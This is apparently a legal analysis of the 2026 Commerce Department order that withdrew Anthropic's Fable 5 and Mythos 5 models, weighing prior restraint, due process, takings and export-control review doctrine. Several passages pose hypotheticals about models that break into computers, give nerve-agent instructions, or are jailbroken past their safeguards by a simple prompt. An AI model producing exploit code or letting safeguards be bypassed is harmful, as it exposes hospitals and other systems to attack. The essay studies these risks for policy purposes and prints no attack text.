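In *Arcara v. Cloud Books*, officials closed an adult bookshop because customers were using it for prostitution. Chief Justice Burger wrote in a footnote that the closure was not a prior restraint, because the owner could sell the same books at another address and nobody had decided in advance that any particular book was forbidden.

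Lutnick's requirement, like the order against the bookseller, did not forbid any topic or opinion, which helps the government. But the bookseller could move to another address, while Anthropic had no equivalent option because the requirement applied to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 wherever Anthropic offered them abroad. The government might answer that Anthropic could still offer Claude Opus 4.8, much as the bookseller could still sell books. Whether that is convincing depends on whether a model is more like a shop or a book. If Fable gives answers that other models cannot, withdrawing it removes something users can't get elsewhere.

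The cause of the harm also differs, because prostitution has nothing to do with reading, while the danger from Fable came through the text and code it wrote. To rely on *Arcara*, the government would need its argument that exploit code does harm only when a computer runs it. That argument is more plausible for a finished attack script than for an explanation of where a program is weak. Justice O'Connor also warned in *Arcara* that the First Amendment would apply if a city used a nuisance law as a pretext for closing a shop because of its books.

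*Alexander v. United States* (1993) concerned the owner of a chain of adult shops and cinemas. A jury convicted him of selling obscene material and of racketeering, and the government took his businesses and almost $9 million. Although most of the stock was not obscene, Chief Justice Rehnquist held that the forfeiture punished past crimes and was not a prior restraint, since the owner could open a new shop the next day with other money. Rehnquist reserved the term for orders that forbid communication before it takes place.

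Rehnquist's definition of a prior restraint in *Alexander* fits Anthropic's situation much better than it fitted the shop owner's, because nobody had convicted Anthropic of anything and the letter dealt only with what the company could do in the future. A government could still cite the case to show that shutting down a speech business is not always a prior restraint.

### Does it matter that people were already using the model?

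A withdrawal order comes after release, so the government may argue that it is not a "prior" restraint. Justice Butler made a similar argument in his dissent in *Near*, noting that the Minnesota court had acted only after nine issues. Hughes replied that a publisher "does not lose his right by exercising it". If Minnesota could not stop the first issue, it could not stop the tenth. A model that has been in service for three days is in much the same position, since the order affects only its future answers.

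Earlier publication matters more to whether a restraint would do any good. In the Pentagon Papers case, Justice White doubted that an injunction could still prevent much harm, because publication had begun and many people already had the documents. This argument is strong for open-weight models but fairly weak for Fable, whose weights Anthropic had kept private. Anthropic would have to rely instead on its finding that other models could reproduce the exploit.

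Until 1985 the State Department's arms export rules required government approval before anyone published certain technical data. The department repealed the requirement after people raised First Amendment concerns, according to the trial court's opinion in *Stagg P.C. v. U.S. Department of State*. Information in the public domain now falls outside the rules. But in 2013 the department warned that someone who combined public facts might create new controlled data, and in 2015 it wrote that information did not count as public if nobody had authorised its release.

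Stagg, a small law firm, wanted to use published technical data as examples in talks and free guides about export law, and sued because it feared prosecution. In its later petition to the Supreme Court, Stagg, P.C. (2017) complained that officials could refuse a licence for any reason, had no meaningful deadline, and did not have to defend a refusal in court. The Court had condemned these faults in *Freedman* and *Lakewood*.

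The Second Circuit held in *Stagg, P.C. v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2020) that the State Department's licensing rules clearly did not cover what Stagg wanted to do. Published information is public whether or not the government approved its release, and it stays public when someone combines it with other published information. The court gave no weight to the department's contrary statements because the text was unambiguous. Stagg therefore did not need a licence, which made its constitutional challenge moot. The ruling prevents the government from enforcing the licence requirement against the firm for those activities, but it leaves open whether the licensing system is constitutional.

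A developer that has published its weights could hope for the same result under the Commerce Department's rules, which also exempt published software. It might win quickly on the wording of the exemption, without the court deciding the free speech question. But the Second Circuit said that while rearranging public data is harmless, altering its technical content may require a licence. By analogy, a company that retrained a public model to be better at hacking could not be sure that the exemption still applied.

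Anthropic had not published the weights, so it could not easily use the exemption, but a court might still avoid the constitutional question. If the court held that answering a foreign customer's prompt is not an export, Anthropic could restore the service without a ruling on prior restraint. The stronger Anthropic's argument about export law, the less likely a court is to decide whether the order violated the First Amendment.

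The early stages of Stagg's case should worry a company that needs its model back within days. According to the firm's petition, the first trial judge assumed that the restraint was unconstitutional and found that it was causing irreparable harm, but still refused a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the rule during the lawsuit. Stagg had asked for an order protecting everyone with controlled data and would not say which data it planned to use, so the judge felt she had "no choice but to assume the worst case scenario", such as secrets about advanced weapons. Anthropic would have had a better chance if it had asked for a narrow order, such as one letting it keep serving existing business customers while it blocked Amazon's technique.

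### The June letter and the *Freedman* safeguards

The letter did not meet any of the three safeguards.

*Freedman* requires the government to go to court and prove its case. Lutnick instead required Anthropic to apply to his own department for a licence, and the government did not have to prove anything to a judge. Under the military-intelligence rule he cited, the department would start from a presumption of denial.

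The restraint also had no fixed end. It applied "until further notice", and HealSecurity reports that it would remain in force until the department sent another letter changing or cancelling it. It lasted 18 days, but nobody could have known that on 12 June. An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security systems, perhaps within weeks, which Anthropic had no control over. The letter also did not preserve the status quo, unless a court was willing to define that as the situation before the release three days earlier.

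Finally, the process did not lead to a prompt court decision. Anthropic's customer Legion LegalTech sued on the eleventh day and signalled that it would seek an injunction (The Next Web, 2026), but the case ended without a ruling.

The earlier press cases suggest that the government could have gone to court first, even if it argues that an emergency left no time. The Pentagon Papers case went from the first restraining order to a Supreme Court decision in 15 days, while Anthropic's models were offline for 18. In *The Progressive*, the government asked for a temporary order, and Judge Warren heard both sides before granting it. Officials spent much of 12 June on the phone with Anthropic and might have had time that day to go before a judge. They would still have needed a legal basis for requesting an order, which the Atomic Energy Act provided in the 1979 *Progressive* case.

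A better answer for the government is that *Freedman* does not apply. Its officials were not reading Fable's answers to decide which ideas to allow, so the proper comparison is with Chicago's park permits in *Thomas*. That is probably right for the government's concern about hacking. But the June letter would have trouble under *Thomas* too. Chicago listed its reasons for refusing a permit, whereas "unacceptable risk" lets the Secretary decide how much risk is too much. In a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office, four House members had to ask Lutnick what criteria and timetable would govern a licence, and who would decide whether to restore access. Rozenshtein called the June letter "standardless". When Lutnick partly restored Mythos 5, he did not say what would have made its safeguards inadequate.

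Even with good procedure, the order might still have been unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case, Brennan explained that *Freedman* was about films that might be obscene, and the First Amendment does not protect obscenity. Where speech is clearly protected, the government must also show an overwhelming danger. On that view, a *Freedman* procedure might let officials stop attack scripts but not millions of ordinary answers.

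### A fault in the model or a message in its answers

Suppose the Commerce Department withdraws three models. One breaks into computers when given a simple prompt, another tells users that the President is corrupt, and a third explains how to make a nerve agent.

The order against the model that criticises the President closely resembles the one struck down in *Near*, and it would almost certainly fail. A prompt hearing and a clear standard would not save it, because the government may not suppress criticism of officials, whatever procedure it follows. The government also could not defend the order by showing that the criticism was false.

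The nerve agent order is closer to *The Progressive*. Because it targets content, officials would have to prove a grave danger and show that the information was not freely available in an equally useful form. Even then, Warren blocked only the technical passages and left the magazine's editors free to criticise nuclear secrecy. The equivalent for a model would be an order to block the dangerous answers. A government that wanted the whole model withdrawn would have to explain why blocking those answers would not work, for example because users kept getting past every filter.

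An order against the model that breaks into computers is the easiest to defend. If officials describe the fault, say which test the model must pass before it can return, and let the developer go to court quickly, a judge could uphold the order without treating it as a prior restraint. The June order was closest to this kind, but officials described neither the fault nor the test in the letter.

The conditions for a model's return can affect whether an order counts as a prior restraint. In *Near*, Hughes was troubled that the newspaper's owners would have to show a judge that their next publication was acceptable. Anthropic's commitments included working with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", in the words of the 26 June letter quoted by Axios. If those standards deal only with hacking, they are much like a safety inspection. If officials used the threat of a new licence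 requirement to influence a model's answers about politics or war, Anthropic would need the government's approval for its speech, and a court would have good reason to apply the rule in *Near*.

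## Must a company be heard before its model is withdrawn?

A company can object to the way officials reached their decision even if a court holds that its model is not speech. The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from depriving anyone of "life, liberty, or property, without due process of law", and courts apply this to companies as well as people. The government nearly always has to give the company some kind of hearing, but in an emergency it may take the model offline first and hold the hearing soon afterwards. No court applied these rules to the June 2026 order, although Anthropic won a due process ruling that August in a separate dispute with the government.

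### What the company stands to lose

A company has a right to a hearing only if the order takes away its liberty or property. Besides land and goods, property includes benefits and permissions, such as a professional licence, that officials may end only for a good reason. A developer owns its model's weights and has contracts with paying customers, so an order to shut the model down would almost certainly take away property.

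The government has a better reply if its order is an export order. In *Buttfield v. Stranahan* (1904), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on importing low-quality tea, reasoning that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations. The Commerce Department could argue that Anthropic had no right to foreign customers. But Anthropic needed no licence when it signed up those customers, and in practice it lost its American customers too. In *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment in U.S.* (2014), Judge Henderson also found that a company had a protected interest in wind farms it had bought, even though the President had the power to undo the deal.

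The fact that the letter named one company strengthens Anthropic's claim to a hearing. The Constitution does not entitle each firm to its own hearing when an agency writes a general rule for a whole industry.

### A test from a disability case

The modern test comes from the Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, consulted his doctor and a psychiatrist, and wrote that he no longer seemed to be disabled. He disagreed by letter, the payments stopped, and he sued because he had not had a full hearing with witnesses first. Justice Powell told courts to weigh three factors:

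- the private interest that the government's action affects;
- the risk that the existing procedure will produce a mistake, and how much extra procedure would reduce that risk;
- the government's interest, including the cost of the extra procedure.

Eldridge lost, six to two. If he later proved he was disabled, he would get back pay. The evidence was mostly medical reports, which officials can judge well on paper, and a hearing for everyone who asked would have been expensive. Powell accepted a cutoff without a prior hearing even though a final decision took more than a year. Justice Brennan noted in dissent that the family had meanwhile faced foreclosure, lost their furniture, and were all sleeping in one bed.

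Powell thought the most important part of fairness was that people knew the case against them and had a chance to answer it. He did not think it required anything like a trial. Before stopping Eldridge's payments, the agency told him its tentative conclusion and its reasons, and let him send more evidence. Its procedures also gave his representative access to the whole file.

Anthropic and the officials disagree about whether the phone calls before the letter gave the company even this much. Due process is flexible, so those calls could have been an adequate first hearing if officials explained the danger clearly enough for Anthropic to respond. A court would have had to determine what the officials said.

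### Weighing the factors for a popular model

Suppose researchers tell an agency that a simple prompt gets past the safeguards of a chatbot with 300 million users, and the agency wants the chatbot offline today.

The company would lose its income from the model while the order lasted, and some customers would switch permanently to a competitor. Eldridge could hope for back pay, but the APA gives a company no damages. This is probably the company's best point, because, as Powell explained, the claim to an earlier hearing depends on showing that a later one could not fully repair the harm. The government would reply that a large developer can rely on income from its other products in the meantime, but a start-up with only one model might not survive.

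An agency acting alone could easily make a mistake, because it may know that a jailbreak prompt works without knowing whether it gives attackers anything new or how soon the company could block it. Engineers can test both and report the results in writing, so a short exchange could prevent a serious error. The officials in Eldridge's case could rely on standard medical reports, but there is no accepted scale yet for the severity of a jailbreak. The company also has an obvious motive to play down the danger, so officials would need time to check its answers.

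The government's main concern would be the time a hearing takes. Powell was worried about the expense of hearings in a programme with about two million disabled workers, but withdrawal orders are rare and the cost of hearing one company is trivial. Delay matters much more, because someone could use the dangerous prompt at any moment. Warning the company adds little to that danger, whereas warning a smuggler before freezing his bank account might let him move the money. The public also has an interest in keeping a useful service. With 300 million users, a dangerous prompt can spread quickly, but a mistaken shutdown also disrupts a great deal of ordinary work.

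If nobody was known to be exploiting the flaw, a court might well require the agency to send the company its evidence and allow a day or two for a written reply. The agency could order the company to block the prompt in the meantime. If attackers were already using the prompt to break into hospitals, the agency could probably act at once. Powell told judges to give substantial weight to officials' good-faith views about fair procedure, which would help the government. But he was describing officials who ran an established system with a guaranteed hearing later, and Congress has not yet created such a system for AI models.

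### When officials may act first

In 1906 Chicago health inspectors demanded 47 barrels of poultry from a cold storage company, claiming that the meat had gone bad. The company wanted a hearing first and argued that there was no hurry because the poultry would keep for three months. The Supreme Court ruled for the city in *North American Cold Storage Company v. City of Chicago* (1908). Justice Peckham reasoned that a hearing could take a long time and that someone would have to guard the poultry until it ended. The legislature could reasonably decide to let inspectors destroy rotten food immediately.

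However, the inspectors' opinion did not bind the owner, who could sue them afterwards, and they would then have to convince a jury that the food had been unfit to eat. Peckham thought this right to sue made the procedure fair. Anthropic had no close equivalent, because a court could have cancelled the letter but could not have compensated the company for its lost income.

The inspectors had also stopped the company's entire business until it handed over the poultry. Peckham thought this looked "arbitrary and wholly indefensible", but he did not have to rule on it because the company's lawyer had not pressed the point. A developer could likewise distinguish blocking a dangerous prompt from withdrawing the whole model. The government would answer that inspectors can separate bad poultry from good, but nobody can be sure of finding every prompt that gets past a model's safeguards.

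Congress can decide in advance that a type of danger justifies acting before a hearing. In 1972 a dam holding coal waste collapsed at Buffalo Creek in West Virginia, killing 124 people. Congress later let the Interior Secretary order a surface mine to stop work at once, and the Supreme Court upheld this power in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining and Reclamation Association* (1981). The law had limits that the June letter lacked. An order expired after 30 days unless officials held a public hearing at or near the mine. For less serious violations, officials had to give the operator a reasonable time to fix the problem before ordering work to stop.

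The mining regulations also treated environmental harm as imminent if it was already happening, or if officials could reasonably expect it before the operator had time to fix the violation. Under the same test, officials dealing with an AI model would compare how soon they expected attacks with how long a new safeguard would take. If the developer needed two weeks and attacks were likely within days, officials could act immediately.

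The danger does not have to be physical. In 1948 federal officials seized shipments of Nutrilite, a food supplement made from alfalfa, watercress, parsley and vitamins, eleven times in four months. They agreed it was harmless but thought the booklet used to sell it misled customers. In *Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry* (1950), Justice Douglas upheld the seizures because each one came with a court case in which the company would get a full hearing. He wrote that this was enough "where only property rights are concerned". Lutnick's letter did not start a court case, and a developer with a free speech claim could argue that more than property was at stake.

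Justice Jackson dissented in *Ewing* because the trial court had found that officials brought so many cases in order to damage the company before it could defend itself. There was no emergency, and the government had known about the product for years. The Court took a similar concern more seriously in *Hodel*. It noted that "a pattern of abuse and arbitrary action" might change the result, but found that three mining orders that officials had later overturned were not enough to show such a pattern.

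Officials also need good reason to believe that the danger is real. In *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation v. Mallen* (1988), a grand jury had indicted the president of an Iowa bank for making false statements to the FDIC, which insures bank deposits, and the agency suspended him without a hearing. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the suspension because depositors needed protection and the grand jury, an independent body, had already found probable cause to believe that he had committed a crime.

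No comparable body had examined the case against Fable 5. The closest thing was Amazon's report, which officials say the NSA had looked at. The government could rely on *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), in which New York suspended a racehorse trainer after a urine test found a drug in his horse. The Court accepted that an expert's word was enough for a temporary suspension, before anyone had challenged it at a hearing. By that standard, Amazon's report was probably enough to show that the safeguards had a hole. It was much weaker evidence that the models would reach foreign military intelligence, which was the risk Lutnick named.

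### When the hearing comes too late

The trainer, John Barchi, nevertheless won his case. New York had suspended him for 15 days, though he insisted that he had not drugged the horse. State law set no deadline for holding a hearing and gave the racing board up to 30 days afterward to decide, while the suspension stayed in force. Barchi could easily have served the full suspension before the state had to prove anything. Justice White held that this violated due process because, once the suspension had begun, Barchi's interest in a quick answer was "paramount" and the state had offered no good reason for delay.

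Anthropic's models were offline three days longer than Barchi was suspended. Barchi also had more warning than Anthropic, because officials told him about the test 16 days before his suspension began and heard his side more than once during that time.

A longer wait can be lawful. In *Mallen*, the Court accepted a procedure that could take 90 days from the banker's request to a decision. It considered how much the delay would hurt him, why the government needed the time, and how likely the suspension was to be a mistake. The indictment had already damaged his reputation and made a mistake less likely. The FDIC had also scheduled his hearing for 19 days after he asked, sooner than the law required.

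A popular model loses customers every day it is offline, and a hurried judgment about a jailbreak is more likely to be wrong than a grand jury's indictment. So a court should expect a hearing on a withdrawal order within days, though both sides might need somewhat longer to run complicated tests. Some bills now before Congress would set deadlines.

The government could argue that Anthropic's talks with officials in Washington were a prompt hearing, and that the company could also have applied for a licence. But the state would have had to prove its case at the hearing Barchi should have had. Anthropic had to persuade the officials in the talks, and would have had to do the same in a licence application.

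### Evidence the government wants to keep secret

A hearing is of little use to a company that doesn't know the government's evidence against it, but evidence of a foreign threat may come from secret sources, such as spies or intercepted messages. *Ralls* is the leading case on this problem.

Ralls was an American company owned by two Chinese nationals. It bought wind farm projects in Oregon near restricted airspace that the Navy used, as LexBlog recounts. President Obama ordered Ralls to sell the projects on the recommendation of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases for security risks. According to Morgan Lewis' *DC Circuit Decision in Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS May Provide a Peek*, the government at the time typically told companies nothing about its reasons, even when the information was unclassified.

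The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that this violated due process. According to Eversheds Sutherland's *DC Circuit Court's Surprising Ruling*, the government owed Ralls notice of the decision, the unclassified information behind it, and an opportunity to rebut that information. The court did not let Ralls keep the wind farms, and it did not require the government to hand over classified evidence.

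Congress had barred courts from reviewing the President's decision in such cases. Crowell & Moring's *Appeals Court Finds Foreign Investor Due More Process Than CFIUS Provided* (2014) explains that Ralls could still challenge the process behind that decision on constitutional grounds. The same reasoning would help a company facing an export order, since Congress has exempted export control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act.

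Under *Ralls*, Commerce would have had to give Anthropic any unclassified evidence that the models might reach foreign military intelligence, and then consider Anthropic's reply. Officials could have withheld a classified NSA assessment. *Ralls* is less helpful on timing because it did not involve a threat that officials had to stop within hours. The same court's earlier rulings on groups that the State Department designates as terrorist organisations are stricter. Midpage's *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014) cites a 2010 decision that required notice and a chance to answer the unclassified evidence before the designation.

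In the terrorism cases, judges may read the classified file in private. This gives the group some protection, but the judges hear only the government's explanation of the file. In *Al Haramain v. Treasury* (2012), about a charity whose assets the Treasury had frozen, the Ninth Circuit held that officials should have tried to reduce this unfairness, for example by writing an unclassified summary or showing the evidence to a lawyer with a security clearance. The charity gained little on this point, because the judges thought the Treasury would have reached the same decision anyway. Both measures would suit a dispute over an AI model, where a summary could describe the dangerous capability without revealing how the government had learned of a foreign plan to use it.

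The D.C. Circuit noted in 2010 that it had not decided whether a designation could stand if it depended critically on secret evidence. If the whole case for withdrawing a model came from intelligence reports, the company might not learn enough to defend itself.

### What the government owes customers

Customers who depend on a model probably have no constitutional right to a hearing, however much they lose. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), federal officials found that a Philadelphia nursing home failed seven of eighteen standards, and decided to stop paying for care there. About 180 elderly residents faced a move that might have harmed their health. Justice Stevens held that the residents had no right to a hearing because the government had acted against the home and affected them only indirectly. He compared them to a defendant's family, who may suffer badly if he goes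 to prison but have no right to take part in his trial.

The residents could use their benefits at another approved home, much as Fable's customers could pay for a different model. Stevens contrasted the residents with customers of a publicly owned utility that wants to cut off their supply over a disputed bill. Those customers have a right to a hearing because they deal with the utility directly. By analogy, a business would have a stronger claim to a hearing if officials named it in an order telling a provider to cut off its access.

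Foreign nationals living in the United States had a better argument than most of Fable's users. The June letter placed the legal duty on Anthropic, but it singled them out as people Anthropic could not serve without a licence. The letter did not restrict American customers, so those customers would have to show that officials had meant to cut them off too.

Stevens left open whether the residents could sue the nursing home. A customer might likewise have a claim under its contract with a model provider, although contracts often excuse a supplier that stops service to obey the law. Stevens also did not decide whether officials would be wise to consult residents before closing a home. Consulting customers before withdrawing an AI model could be quick and useful, since a hospital could explain within hours what it uses the model for and how long it would need to switch.

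### Could the company claim compensation?

The Fifth Amendment also forbids the government to take private property for public use "without just compensation", a clause quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Takings Decisions of the U.S. Supreme Court* (2015). A company probably could not use this clause to get around the APA's bar on damages for a short shutdown. Justia's *When Property is Taken* describes a long-standing view that the government owes nothing for losses caused by health and safety rules. Courts no longer treat that view as absolute, and they consider how much use of the property the owner has left. In *Hodel*, the Court rejected a general takings challenge to the mining law partly because landowners could still use their land in other ways.

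Anthropic kept the weights of both models and resumed business after 18 days. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that even a 32-month ban on building near Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. A permanent ban that left a model worthless would give the developer a stronger takings claim, but the Court warned in 1992 that owners of commercial goods, unlike landowners, should expect that new rules may make those goods worthless. A takings claim also depends on the government having had the authority to act, so it is hard to combine with an argument that Commerce exceeded its powers.

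## What must the agency explain, and who can take it to court?

A company that thinks an agency has exceeded its powers would normally sue under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), and the agency would have to defend its reasons on a written record. But Congress has exempted export controls from most of the APA. A company that receives a letter like the June 2026 one can still sue, but it has to show a constitutional violation or a very clear breach of a statute. It also needs a ruling before the government lifts the order.

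### What agencies normally have to do

Under the APA, an agency making a rule for a whole industry must publish a proposal, let anyone comment on it and explain the final version. The rule usually cannot take effect until 30 days after publication. An ordinary agency would have to follow these steps to order the withdrawal of every model above a certain level of hacking ability, and developers, customers and security researchers could object in advance.

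An agency may skip the comment period for "good cause" if comments would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest, but it must give its reasons. In *Jifry v. FAA* (2004), the D.C. Circuit accepted this justification for rules issued after the September 11 attacks that let the government take licences away from pilots it considered a security threat. An agency that knew attackers were already using an AI model would have a similar justification, unless it had known about the problem for months.

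Rules that involve "a military or foreign affairs function" are exempt from the comment process. Some courts apply this exemption only if a public debate would clearly damage relations with other countries, because officials could otherwise use it for almost any rule that affects foreigners.

A letter to one company is usually an order rather than a rule, and the APA requires much less of an agency when it issues an order. The agency does not have to invite comments. If it refuses an application, it must briefly say why. Before it withdraws a licence, it must normally warn the holder in writing and allow time to comply, unless public health or safety requires faster action.

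The main protection is that a court can later review the decision and set it aside as arbitrary. In 1981 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration dropped a rule that would have required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, because it expected manufacturers to choose belts that drivers could easily detach. The Supreme Court found this arbitrary in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) because the agency had never considered simply requiring airbags. By the same reasoning, officials who withdrew a whole model would have to explain why they had not ordered the provider to block the dangerous requests instead.

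The agency must also rely on the evidence and reasons it had when it decided. In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Transportation Secretary had approved a motorway through a Memphis park without explaining why. The Supreme Court refused to rely on statements that officials had written for the lawsuit. Under ordinary APA review, the official evaluation that export control chief Jeffrey Kessler later mentioned to Congress would help the government only if it was in the agency's files on 12 June.

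An agency's stated reason must be its real one. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), then-Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said he wanted a citizenship question on the census to help enforce voting rights law, but the record showed that he had decided on the question first and looked for a reason later, so the Supreme Court sent the decision back to the department. A company could cite this case if it suspected that Lutnick's concern about foreign military intelligence was a cover for another motive. The government would reply that officials really were worried about Chinese access.

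A company that gets this kind of review at least sees the government's file. In a separate case, the Pentagon had to submit the record behind its measures against Anthropic, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California called that record "slim" in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

### What Congress removed for export controls

The exemption in 50 U.S.C. 4821 frees "the functions exercised" under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 from the APA's provisions on rulemaking, hearings, licences and judicial review. Commerce therefore doesn't have to invite comments under the APA or give even brief reasons for refusing a licence, and a company cannot use the APA to have an arbitrary decision set aside.

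This makes sense for chips, because if Commerce had to publish a proposed restriction and wait for comments, foreign buyers could stock up in the meantime. The concern is weaker for a hosted model because customers cannot stockpile access, though an attacker could use the extra weeks to do harm.

The Export Administration Act of 1979 also had this exemption. According to the National Academies, which advise the government on science and technology, it was the only major export control statute that exempted Commerce's actions from APA review. But the Act's text, in the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review*, includes Congress's statement that it wanted the public to have a meaningful opportunity to comment on new controls where practicable. Section 4821 has no such statement. It requires the President to notify two congressional committees before amending the export regulations,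 but a letter to one company does not amend them.

Under an exception in section 4821, Commerce can impose a civil penalty under the 2018 Act only after notice and a formal hearing. Anthropic could therefore have got a fuller hearing by ignoring the letter and waiting for Commerce to fine it, but it would also have risked criminal prosecution. The Freedom of Information Act is not among the provisions that section 4821 removes, so anyone can still request records. However, agencies have 20 working days to respond, longer than the whole order lasted, and they may withhold classified material.

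### What a company can still argue

Courts may still hear constitutional claims against a decision they cannot review under the APA. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the CIA had dismissed an employee after he told the agency he was gay. The statute let the director dismiss anyone whenever he thought it advisable, so the Supreme Court held that judges had no standard for reviewing the decision under the APA. But it let the employee pursue his constitutional claims because Congress had not clearly barred courts from hearing them. Section 4821 does not mention constitutional claims, so Anthropic could still have argued that the letter restricted speech or denied it a fair hearing.

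A company can also claim that officials acted ultra vires, or beyond the powers that a statute gave them. Judges developed this kind of claim themselves, and it does not depend on the APA. In *Changji Esquel v. Raimondo*, the leading case under the 2018 Act, Katsas (2022) applied three conditions for the D.C. Circuit:

- Congress has not expressly ruled out all judicial review.
- The challenger has no other procedure for getting the claim reviewed.
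- The agency plainly exceeded its powers and violated a specific prohibition that is clear and mandatory.

The challenger ran a spinning mill in Xinjiang, where the United States had found that China was imprisoning Uyghurs and using forced labour (Justia, *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo*, 2022). Commerce put the mill on its Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign organisations. The company argued that Congress had specified which threats justify a listing and had not included human rights abuses. The government replied that "Congress nowhere prohibited" listings for other threats, according to a brief quoted by MLex (2022). Katsas sided with the government and refused to suspend the listing, relying partly on a clause that lets Commerce take any other necessary action that the law does not prohibit.

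FedEx also lost an ultra vires claim in 2022. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority by holding delivery companies liable for helping with a customer's illegal export even if they knew nothing about it. Millett (2022) found no violation clear enough to justify intervening.

The Supreme Court (2025) confirmed how narrow ultra vires claims are in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas*. Texas and a local company, Fasken, wanted to stop a licence for storing nuclear waste in the west of the state, but the law on reviewing such licences did not allow them to sue. The Court held that they could not get around this with an ultra vires claim that merely argued the agency had misread its statute. Such a claim requires the agency to have acted entirely beyond its powers and against a specific prohibition. Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Hints Nuclear Regulatory Body Can Issue Licenses*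 reports that the Court called the claim a "Hail Mary pass", meaning an attempt that rarely succeeds.

This test weakens some of the best arguments against the June letter. It is doubtful that answering a foreigner's prompt is an export, but no provision specifically forbids Commerce from treating it as one. A judge could think Commerce was probably wrong and still uphold the letter.

A company would have a better chance of challenging an order based on the emerging-technology provision that Lutnick cited, because that provision requires public comment and bars restrictions on "informational materials". The bar is the kind of specific prohibition the test requires, though it is far from clear that it covers a model's answers. But Lutnick also relied on the military-intelligence rule, which has neither limit, so a company would have to defeat both grounds.

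### How broad readings of old statutes have fared

The Supreme Court has recently been sceptical when the executive branch claims new powers under old statutes. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), it ended a 40-year-old doctrine under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, so judges must now decide for themselves what the statute means. Moloney (2025), in *BIS Meets Loper Bright*, warned that this exposes the export control bureau to challenge, because the bureau relies on broad terms such as "national security" and has kept expanding them without clear justification.

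*Loper Bright* may help challengers less than Moloney's warning suggests. Chief Justice Roberts based the decision largely on section 706 of the APA, from which Congress exempted export controls. The ultra vires test also gives agencies much of the deference that *Loper Bright* took away.

In February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that IEEPA, the main sanctions statute, does not let the President impose tariffs. The statute lets him "regulate" imports in an emergency, and Roberts held that this word could not support a power to tax any product from any country. In almost half a century, no earlier President had used IEEPA to impose tariffs. Anthropic could similarly argue that the June letter lacks precedent. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the letter an "unprecedented" use of export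 control law.

The government has good answers. Tariffs are taxes, which the Constitution assigns to Congress, whereas Congress has for generations let the executive branch restrict exports. IEEPA has no counterpart to section 4821. The ruling also left intact the President's power to block dealings with foreigners in an emergency, so it would not help much against a sanctions order that stopped a company from serving them. Three of the six justices in the majority wanted especially clear authorisation from Congress for a power of such economic importance, while the other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. A letter about two models is a much smaller matter than worldwide tariffs, although the power behind it could reach every American developer.

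The tariff ruling is therefore a better guide to how judges would treat a novel sanctions order than to how they would treat another export control letter.

### Appealing inside the department

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Appeals and Judicial Review* regulations let anyone "directly and adversely affected" by the bureau's action appeal within 45 days. A company cannot use this procedure to challenge a regulation or a refusal to remove the company from the Entity List. "Is informed" letters are not among the exclusions, so Anthropic could probably have appealed.

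The appeal goes to the Under Secretary for Industry and Security, who must decide it "within a reasonable time" and give written reasons. Written reasons would have been useful, since Lutnick's letter contained no facts about the threat. But the Under Secretary, Kessler, would have been reviewing a letter that his own superior had signed, and he could have refused to hold a hearing. The order would have stayed in force during the appeal unless he agreed to suspend it.

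A company might still want to appeal within the agency before suing, because judges sometimes expect challengers to try the agency's own procedure first. The APA normally excuses them from this step if the order stays in force during the appeal, but an export company cannot rely on the APA.

### The customer that sued

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued over the letter on 23 June in the federal court in Washington (*Legion LegalTech v. United States*, No. 1:26-cv-02225). Anthropic itself never sued. Legion's software drafts court documents such as pleadings and motions (Thubron, *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*). Legion stated in its complaint that it had a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5 and that the model was "integral" to its platform (quoted in MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5*, 2026).

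Legion argued that the government had exceeded its authority under the export Act, IEEPA and the APA. The export Act claim would have faced the strict ultra vires test. Lutnick had not relied on IEEPA, though the emerging-technology provision adopts some of IEEPA's limits. The APA claim had to overcome the exemption in section 4821. Legion might have replied that the exemption covers only functions exercised "under" the export Act, so an order that went beyond the Act would not qualify. A court would probably have been reluctant to agree, because the exemption would then disappear whenever a challenger was right that an order exceeded the Act.

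Legion probably had the concrete injury that standing requires, even though the letter regulated Anthropic. The government meant the letter to stop Anthropic from serving people like Legion's Canadian developers without a licence, so their loss of access was a direct result of the letter. The government could argue that the American staff lost access because Anthropic was unable to check nationality.

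The Supreme Court's decision in *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025) would have helped Legion with this objection. The Court let fuel producers challenge emissions rules for car makers, because rules that push manufacturers towards electric cars predictably reduce petrol sales. A general shutdown was also predictable, at least if officials knew that Anthropic could not sort its users. A ruling for Legion would probably have restored its access, because Anthropic wanted to bring the models back.

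Accounts differ on who still lacked access when Legion sued. Thubron wrote that Anthropic had already restored Fable 5 with nationality checks, which would have left only the Canadian staff without it. But The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported that the models were still offline, which is consistent with the 1 July date Anthropic gave for Fable's return.

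### Getting a model back during the case

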